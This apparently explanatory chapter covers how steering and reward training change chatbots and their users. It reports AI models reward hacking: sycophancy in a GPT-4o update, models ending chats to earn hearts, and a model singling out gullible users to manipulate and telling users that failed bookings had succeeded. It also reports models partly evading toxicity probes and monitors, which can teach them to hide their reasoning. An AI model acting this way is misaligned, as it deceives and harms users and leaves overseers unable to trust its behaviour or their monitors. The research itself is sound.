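The small model treats each conversation as if the user arrived fresh, but she may carry over whatever the last one did to her. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose a way to measure this. Their residual human state covers whatever matters for the person's role, such as skill, reliance on the AI, biases and motivation. The effect of an interaction is the difference between her state after it and the state she would have reached through some specified alternative:

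residual effect = state after this history − state after the alternative history

Comparing her with how she was before would be misleading, because people also learn, forget and calm down on their own. For a steered chatbot, the alternative to compare against could be the same chatbot with the steering turned off, instead of a life without AI.

The framework separates how well someone does with the AI from what they can do afterwards. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a classroom experiment in which students practised mathematics with an AI tutor and then took an exam without it. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, but its estimated effect on the exam was −0.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.2 to 3.3. This shows that a good session may indicate little about learning, although the exam came only minutes after the practice and so didn't measure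 what students remembered later.

One conversation can also improve some things and worsen others. In a study of 86 medical students, some trained with an AI that was usually right but made one systematic error. When they later worked without the AI, they made the same error in 26 percent of the critical cases, compared with 1 percent for students who had trained without it. On other cases they did slightly better, making almost no errors while the other students erred in about 2 percent. An average over all cases would have hidden much of the increase in the systematic error.

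Effects may also change after the conversation ends. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues examined an experiment in which 375 people who firmly held a misconception about psychology either talked to an AI that corrected it, read a textbook correction or had a neutral AI conversation. The AI's correction worked best immediately afterward, and both corrections still outperformed the neutral conversation two months later. If the gap between corrected and comparison groups narrows, the corrected group may have slipped back or the comparison group may have caught up. A designer who follows up only with users who had steered conversations can't tell which happened, so she needs to follow both groups for as long as the benefit is supposed to last.

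## Checking whether training has taught the model to satisfy the measure

In-context reward hacking ends with the conversation, but training can make the same behaviour persist in later conversations, including unmeasured ones. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates its chat models using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The result depends on how these signals are weighted. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

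OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If it has four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. The replies tie when it has one third. Two changes that each shift 0.2 of the weight towards pleasing the user could therefore pass when tested separately but fail together. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

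The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

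Before releasing the update, OpenAI used offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a good result on the same kind of signal was almost guaranteed and was little evidence that the replies were better. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than these impressions and released the update.

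Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle changes. These changes are sensible, but the sycophancy tests only detect a kind of failure that has already occurred.

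An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later resent it, but not with users who remain pleased with a chatbot that misleads them.

### A live experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published a similar experiment with the figures that OpenAI left out. Users of its chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts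 differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table shows changes relative to the baseline.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. A designer who waits for transcripts this absurd will notice the problem late. Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already risen by 1.3 percentage points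 in the moderate version, compared with 2.1 in the aggressive one.

The farewells explain only a little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. If that ratio held, 2.1 percentage points more farewells would add about 2 percent to the number of hearts, but the aggressive version gained 28 percent. Most of the rise probably came from its more cheerful tone, which the researchers found both by reading replies and by using an automatic classifier. Deleting the word "bye" would therefore have removed the visible symptom but left most of the effect.

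Before training, the reward model's average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test could not show whether the score would still correlate with good replies once a model was trained to raise it. The same gap exists for TRACE, whose designers proposed it as a reward but did not train a model on it.

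Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users staying. When the share of a new user's replies that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. A company that measures long-term satisfaction by whether people come back may therefore be using a second measure that rises with hearts.

### Singling out the users who reward harm

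An average over a million prompts can hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They used simulated users, played by language models, in four kinds of conversation:

- A user talks about a personal problem and wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
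- A user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and only the chatbot can see the error.
- A user is undecided about a risky step, such as skipping an important medicine.
- A user asks political questions that reveal a strong opinion.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

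At first, every simulated user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful replies could earn a better rating. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, played down the risks of harmful actions and endorsed political violence.

They then made the first setting more realistic by having most users give harmful replies low ratings. The model could read notes from each user's earlier conversations, which gave clues to the user's character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Two test conversations used the same message from a restaurant worker about losing his temper at work and at home, but the notes described him as independent in one and gullible in the other. The chatbot urged the independent man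 to look for the causes of his anger. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

Spot checks can easily miss such behaviour. If 2 percent of users get harmful replies, a random sample of 100 conversations, each with a different user, has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them (0.98 to the power of 100). The designer would have to read 149 conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and one bad transcript could look like an accident.

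Here the model had to work out from notes which users it could manipulate. A state-steered dialogue system may make this targeting easier by giving the model a label such as "user distressed". If distressed users tend to reward reassurance whether or not it is true, training on their ratings can teach the model to give false reassurance when it sees that label. To test for this, the tester can adapt the matched pair above by keeping the user's message fixed, changing only the label or the notes, and comparing the replies before and after training. The designer may have intended a change in tone, but any change in the facts or the advice needs an explanation.

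### Repairs that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It had several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a ticket request for a film festival failed, the model warned the user that reading subtitles all weekend would be tiring.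 The user never learned about the error, and a judge who saw only the friendly advice would have had little reason to object.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal much either. On one test of sycophancy, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored 0.13. The model that had also trained on safety examples scored 0.06, even though it still behaved harmfully in the therapy-like conversations. Such benchmarks contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour, so a developer who wants to find it has to test on conversations like those used in training, with the same kind of notes and labels.

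These results show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. The experimenters wrote the instructions that made a simulated user gameable, and in these settings a harmful reply often earned the highest rating. The cues in the 2 percent experiment were also fairly obvious. Subtler cues still worked in some follow-up tests, but half of the users in those tests were gameable, and the model sometimes had slightly more trouble distinguishing them from other users. A larger model might be better at spotting vulnerable users, or its safety training might be harder to undo, but an experiment on one small model can't show which.

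Evidence from real conversations supports part of the account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average. When the risk was to a user's beliefs, it arose most often from the model validating what the user already thought. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for a partner or relative and later said they regretted it, but a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have counted as a success.

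Those ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and the study did not train a model on them. The study shows that real feedback can reward the kind of reply that worried Williams and colleagues, but not that a model in use has learned to pick out the people who give that feedback. Han and colleagues found the biggest gains in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where targeting would matter most, but they compared types of conversation, not types of user.

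### How much of the problem comes from feedback

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 complicate the view that training on people's preferences produces sycophants because people like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of people's comparisons between AI models' replies. It separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, since a chatbot ought to agree with a user who is right.

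In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in the second collection and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The results also depended on who compared the replies and what instructions they were given. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

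Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure. One is the automated judge that many companies use in place of human raters. In a test on a small Llama model, telling the judge to stress values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than telling it to play them down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so ordinary instructions may have a smaller one. The other source, which requires no training, is a matching profile of the user placed directly before the question. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An inserted reading of the user's state occupies much the same place, which is a reason to measure agreement with and without the reading before attributing any increase to training.

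Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, which comes later. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

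One exception is OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions in 79.6 percent of cases after fine-tuning and 93.5 percent in its final version. The results also do not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o, because the open models were not trained on ratings from a chatbot's own users. But they do show that a high sycophancy score in a finished model is not enough to identify which training stage caused it. To measure the effect of her own reward, a designer has to score the model both just before and after training with it.

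The example answers used in fine-tuning may come from earlier models, so a habit that one model learned from a reward can pass to the next model as ordinary training data. This is how ChatGPT came to talk about goblins.

### The goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included goblins at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the increases did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 a few months later, mentions of the creatures became even more common.

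"Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins. Its replies mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other ChatGPT replies. OpenAI had used a reward for playful language to teach the model this personality. The company compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the replies with those words higher.

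The reward applied only when the instructions for the Nerdy personality were present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. Some of its replies then became fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats the case as a feedback loop that passed from one model to the next.

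Removing a faulty reward does not remove the habits that it has already put into the training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The model's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used these words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction not to use them to its coding tool, Codex.

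Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a steered chatbot could acquire a less visible habit in the same way. If a company rewards a soothing style only in conversations that its detector flags as distressed, the style may still spread to unflagged ones. The student who asks about standard errors could then get reassurance and a vaguer explanation even when she is calm. Comparing steered and unsteered conversations on the current version could miss this, since both use the same retrained model. The designer also needs to compare unsteered conversations across model versions.

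OpenAI's method of tracing the cause would also work here. The designer looks for words and habits that have become more common since the last version. For each one, she compares pairs of replies to the same message, one with the habit and one without, and checks which gets the higher reward. She doesn't need to predict what the model might learn, so she can find habits nobody would have thought to list as risks, such as mentioning pigeons.

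### A diagnostic score that training made useless

A company may try to protect itself with a second score that warns when a model is chasing the reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how such a score can fail. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

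Each quantity is measured in standard deviations above the original model's average, capped at 3. The reward is higher for responses that sound like a lawyer, regardless of whether they answer the question correctly or at all.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent, almost entirely because fewer replies ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The share that did fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, but on only about 35 questions. The average reply grew from 107 to 193 words. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but the software stopped every reply at 256 tokens, which is well short of that, so many replies may have been cut off before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell this apart from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and they trained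 only once, with one set of weights.

To detect this kind of failure, they had designed a Confidence Theater Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more a reply looks like legal writing. It uses the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depends almost entirely on length. Its average rose from 0.84 before training to 0.98 afterwards. Replies had scored anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but nearly all scored close to 0.99 afterwards, so the score no longer distinguished one reply from another. The average was already high before training, and the score did not show that the model had stopped answering, though the rise in the average could be counted as a warning.

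Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share its structure with the reward. Their other results suggest that this is necessary but not sufficient. A separate check for whether citations had a plausible form was so lenient that passing it meant almost nothing. All twelve case names it extracted from the trained model's replies passed, including some that resembled real cases with part of the name missing.

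Plain accuracy worked much better. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it fell from 50 percent at step 15 of training to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, out of 476 steps. Someone watching it could have stopped the run within the first tenth. In a steered chatbot, a frustration score and a "rapport" score that both respond to apologies and thanks would move together, so their agreement would confirm nothing. It is harder to check whether the student can now explain a standard error, but apologies wouldn't affect the result.

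### Training against probes

A designer who cares about honesty or hidden intentions often has no known answers to check against, as she would with legal questions. She might instead train on a probe, rewarding the model when the probe finds less of some unwanted property in its internal activity. A model can learn to write replies that look good, and its internal activity may be harder to fake. But training could also teach the model to satisfy the probe without removing the property, which would spoil both the training and the probe's value as a monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Rogero reports a similar problem with monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They help to find misbehaviour, but training against them can teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

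Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested how well probes still work after such training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, which gave toxic replies to 23 percent of a set of hostile comments. The model wrote five replies to each training comment, a scorer picked the least and most toxic, and they trained the model to prefer the least toxic. The scorer was an ordinary text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes. After training, Wehner and Fritz fitted new probes to the trained model and measured their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

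| Scorer used in training | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Toxicity was easier to detect after training on probes than after training on the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probes gives the model an incentive to keep the features that separate good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation may be that the probe only chooses between finished texts in this method, so training does not favor changes to the model's internal activity unless its words change too.

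They also tried a more direct method, in which the model was trained on toxic comments and penalized whenever the probe's reading was high. The model can lower this penalty by changing only its internal activity. The penalty reduced toxic replies only slightly, from 38 percent to 35 percent. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for probes on a model trained without the penalty, but a new probe fitted to the penalized model reached 0.973. So the model seems to have partly evaded the probe used in training, but a new probe could still detect toxicity.

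These effects are small and the experiment was noisy. Wehner and Fritz trained each version once and counted toxic replies to 100 comments, so the gap between 14 and 15 percent is a single reply. Toxicity is also visible in the text, which makes it a poor stand-in for deception. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic thoughts or had only stopped writing them down.

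*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) extended the direct method to larger models and to honesty as well as harmfulness. It mainly compares frozen probes, which stay the same throughout training, with probes that the researchers refit after every update of the model. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, which is complete success by that measure, but the harmfulness of the replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell. On a test that pressed Qwen3-14B to contradict its own stated beliefs, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and general abilities hardly declined.

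New probes could still detect both properties after training. Their AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99. The study takes this as evidence against a general ban on training with such tools, but calls for more research and notes that stronger training pressure could change the result.

The result is encouraging, but a property can remain readable without the model's behaviour improving. A new probe could also still detect harmfulness in the models trained against frozen probes, and those models went on giving harmful replies. In addition, the main test of readability used examples from the same collection as the probes' training data. A probe can recognise harmful text in such a collection and still miss a new kind of misbehaviour by the model itself.

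The replies also changed in unintended ways. A probe penalises a bad state without specifying a good reply. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model didn't refuse but gave a recipe for a chicken dish that it described as "bomb". Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of replies to harmful requests, and many of the other replies, especially from Mistral 7B, were incoherent. The honesty training had no such side effect, and its replies stayed coherent. A steering system trained to lower a probe's reading of "user is being misled" might likewise produce replies that avoid misleading the user by saying very little.

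Both sides of the dispute expect a model trained against a fixed probe for long enough to learn to evade it, but they disagree about whether refitting the probe prevents this. So far, the evidence in favour of refitting comes from models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that a monitor's reading can be close to zero after training while the unwanted behaviour continues.

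A designer who trains on a probe should therefore expect its reading to fall, and should not treat the fall as evidence that the model has improved. She can fit a new probe to the retrained model to check whether she can still monitor the property. To learn whether the model behaves better, she has to have people or a separate test judge its replies without seeing the probe's score, and count how often the behaviour occurs. If the reading falls but the count does not, the training has taught the model to satisfy the measure, and the safest course is to go back to the version from before that training.

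## Checking how users adapt to being steered

Users, like models, can adapt to a steering rule. Some exaggerate their feelings to get a response they want, and others hide them to avoid one they dislike.

### Callers who exaggerate

Suppose a support bot rates each caller's displayed anger from 1 to 10 and passes anyone at 6 or above to a human. The designer wants to help callers whose real anger is at least 6. But every caller wants a human and will exaggerate by up to 3 points to get one, so everyone whose real anger is 3 or above gets through.

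*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury designs a classifier. The Contestant knows about it and may change his input before he is classified, but only if the benefit of a better result outweighs the burden of making the change. The Jury wants to classify him by his original input, so it needs a rule that still works after he has reacted to it. For the support bot, the input is the anger a user displays, and the user will exaggerate it by at most 3 points to reach a human.

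The designer therefore raises the threshold to 9. A caller whose real anger is 6 can still reach it by exaggerating and a caller at 5 can't, so the rule again picks out the people she had in mind. But this works only if everyone exaggerates, because an honest caller at 6, 7 or 8 no longer gets through.

The table assumes two callers at each level of real anger, one honest and one who exaggerates as far as necessary.

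| Threshold | Honest callers wrongly refused | Exaggerators wrongly let through | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the number of mistakes here. It only makes honest callers pay for them. More generally, let q be the share of callers who exaggerate and t the threshold, between 6 and 9. For ten callers, one at each level,

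expected mistakes = q × (9 − t) + (1 − q) × (t − 6)

If a fifth of callers exaggerate, a threshold of 6 leads to 0.6 mistakes and a threshold of 9 leads to 2.4. The higher threshold leads to fewer mistakes only if more than half of callers exaggerate. Even then, denying a human to an angry caller who doesn't exaggerate may be worse than transferring a mildly annoyed caller to one.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that come as close as one likes to the lowest possible error when the cost of changing the input has a fairly simple form. The general problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a case of performative prediction, and proves that no algorithm can always find even a locally best rule in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are the same. This result concerns the worst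 case, and a designer with a single threshold can try all ten values. But she lacks information about her callers, such as how many of them exaggerate and by how much.

She can look for signs of this in the log. If callers exaggerate only as much as they need to reach the threshold of 6, those whose true level is 3, 4 or 5 will all display a 6, so scores will cluster there with very few just below. A quirk of the detector could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, she can raise the threshold to 7 for a random group of callers and check after some weeks whether their scores cluster at 7 instead.

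To check how callers adapt to steering, an evaluator has to randomise by caller rather than by call. A caller who has learned to exaggerate will probably do it every time he rings, even in unsteered calls. Steered and unsteered calls would then look alike, and the evaluator might conclude that steering had no effect on how people behave. Even when callers are randomised, those in one group can pass tips to those in the other.

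### The router in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the main deployed system that measures messages and changes models in response. OpenAI launched its router with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, took the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and what the user explicitly asked for. Users could write "think hard about this" to get the reasoning model.

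OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including when users manually switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

GPT-5's launch went badly. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the automatic switcher had at times made GPT-5 perform significantly worse. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes users who resented losing control over which model they got, and some who suspected the company of deceiving them. Others missed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a Reddit user's post saying GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes.

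OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, said it had fixed the faulty routing and promised to show which model was answering. It also brought back manual control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that Altman expected most users to want Auto, the mode that kept the router.

The router greatly increased the use of reasoning. According to Altman's figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, reasoning use rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans. So few free users had been choosing the reasoning model themselves that a router could make a real difference to them. The figures don't show how many of the extra questions needed reasoning.

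### Routing emotional messages

In September 2025, OpenAI extended routing from difficult questions to sensitive ones. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the router would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

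By the end of the month, the trigger had broadened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided message by message, and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Users who didn't ask were not told that their messages had gone to another model. The Decoder described tests in which harmless personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona, also went to a stricter model. Only one user ran these tests, though others confirmed similar results. Critics called the system patronising. The tests also show how people can learn a rule that a company has not published. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the Contestant needs to know the rule.

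The complaints peaked in November, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder reported that users who had chosen GPT-4o said they got replies from another model after venting about work, playing out a fight in Dungeons & Dragons or writing something mildly romantic. Some asked for a way to turn the router off. The Decoder also noted that these users were unusually engaged and that most people never explore the choice of models.

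It isn't entirely clear which model handled messages from distressed users during these months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that from 3 October the router sent such messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, because it now handled them as well as the reasoning model and replied sooner. But some users who complained in November had seen the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", which suggests that a small reasoning model still answered some rerouted messages.

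### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router that automatically switched ChatGPT to reasoning for users of the free plan and of Go, a low-cost subscription. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select reasoning manually. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was "to maximize choice". This is not very convincing as a full explanation, because letting users turn the router off would have given them more choice.

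The Decoder, citing Wired, gives two other reasons. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost more to run. OpenAI told Wired that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes cost. Each of these motives would favor the same decision, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

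Gizmodo also treats December as when OpenAI stopped sending distressed users to a reasoning model, but OpenAI says it had already changed that policy in October.

Paying users kept the router for another nine months. In March 2026 it became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", and on 14 September OpenAI also retired automatic switching for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes.

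OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the controls available at the end of October 2026. Paying users choose a level of thinking with a slider, free and Go users have a Think button, and Business workspaces still have a setting that adds thinking automatically. By then, some of the router's work had moved into the models. From November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant could reason briefly about a harder question without handing it to another model.

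### Gaming, control and dissatisfaction

Very little of this history shows gaming. Someone who writes "think hard about this" because the question is hard, or picks Fast because they are in a hurry, is using a control that OpenAI advertised. The anger over GPT-4o shows dissatisfaction, and the rise in reasoning use mostly reflects the router's own decisions.

Users would be gaming the system if, for example, they added "think hard" to a request for a birthday greeting in the hope of getting more computing power, or reworded a desperate message to sound calm so that it would stay with the model they prefer. The reports on the backlash include no count of either.

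A router trained on user behaviour can learn the wrong thing from honest users as well as dishonest ones. Suppose the router sends 1,000 messages to the reasoning model, and dissatisfied users switch to another model after 100 of them. In 30 cases, the question was easy and the router had made a mistake. In 50, the question was hard but the user didn't want to wait, and in 20 the user preferred the other model's tone. If training counts every switch as a mistake, the router's error rate will appear to be 10 percent instead of 3. The next version will send fewer hard questions to the reasoning model, and more people will get quick but wrong answers.

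Measuring correctness can offset this in mathematics or programming, where somebody can check the result, but it helps little with advice about a family quarrel. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much weight it gave each signal.

Outside the router, OpenAI also shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. But a user who accepts a fast answer may not know that a slower one would have been better.

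Legitimate control distorts the data in a less obvious way. Experienced users learn to add "think hard" to their hard questions, so their unmarked questions are mostly easy. A router trained on their messages may underestimate how often unmarked questions need reasoning. That would hurt newcomers who ask hard questions without knowing to add the phrase.

The more people game the system by attaching the phrase to trivial requests, the less it indicates difficulty, and a router trained on correctness may learn to ignore it. Someone with a hard question then loses a control that used to work, much as the honest caller loses her route to a human when the threshold rises to 9. A designer can avoid some of this by treating an explicit request as an instruction and leaving it out of the data used to estimate difficulty. This is easier with a button or slider than with a phrase, because the choice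 is separate from the message.

If a company trained its safety switch on the same signals, the damage could be worse. Users who dislike being switched would rate the stricter model's replies poorly or go back to their old model. In training, these reactions would count as evidence that the switch had been unnecessary, even when it was right.

### Students who game tutoring software

Education researchers have studied gaming for much longer. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report to 1973, when students received computer instruction by teletype. Later work mostly concerns intelligent tutoring systems, which set problems, give hints and track what each student seems to know. A student can keep clicking for hints until the software reveals the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 in turn until one is right. The software then records progress even though the student has hardly thought about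 the problem.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reports on 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who were learning to draw scatterplots with such a system. Two observers watched the students in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, out of the corner of an eye so that students wouldn't know who was being watched. They made 563 observations, about eight per student, and saw 24 percent of the students gaming at least once. The true share was probably higher, because a student who gamed a tenth of the time would have a 43 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 8) of never being seen gaming in eight observations.

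Gaming took up only 3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for chatting about other things, but it was the only kind of off-task behaviour with a significant link to learning. Its correlation with the final test score was −0.38, and still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for earlier knowledge and general achievement. The correlation for chatting was −0.19 and not significant, so lost time can't be the main explanation for the link between gaming and lower scores.

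Students who know little may be more likely to game, which would make gaming a symptom of poor results rather than a cause. To check this, Baker and colleagues compared the eight students who gamed most with 24 who never gamed and had similarly low scores before the lesson (8 percent for the gaming group and 7 percent for the others). After the lesson, the gaming group scored 44 percent and the others 68 percent. The difference is large, but with only eight students in one group it was just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.10), and the groups may also have differed in motivation.

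### How researchers detect it and what causes it

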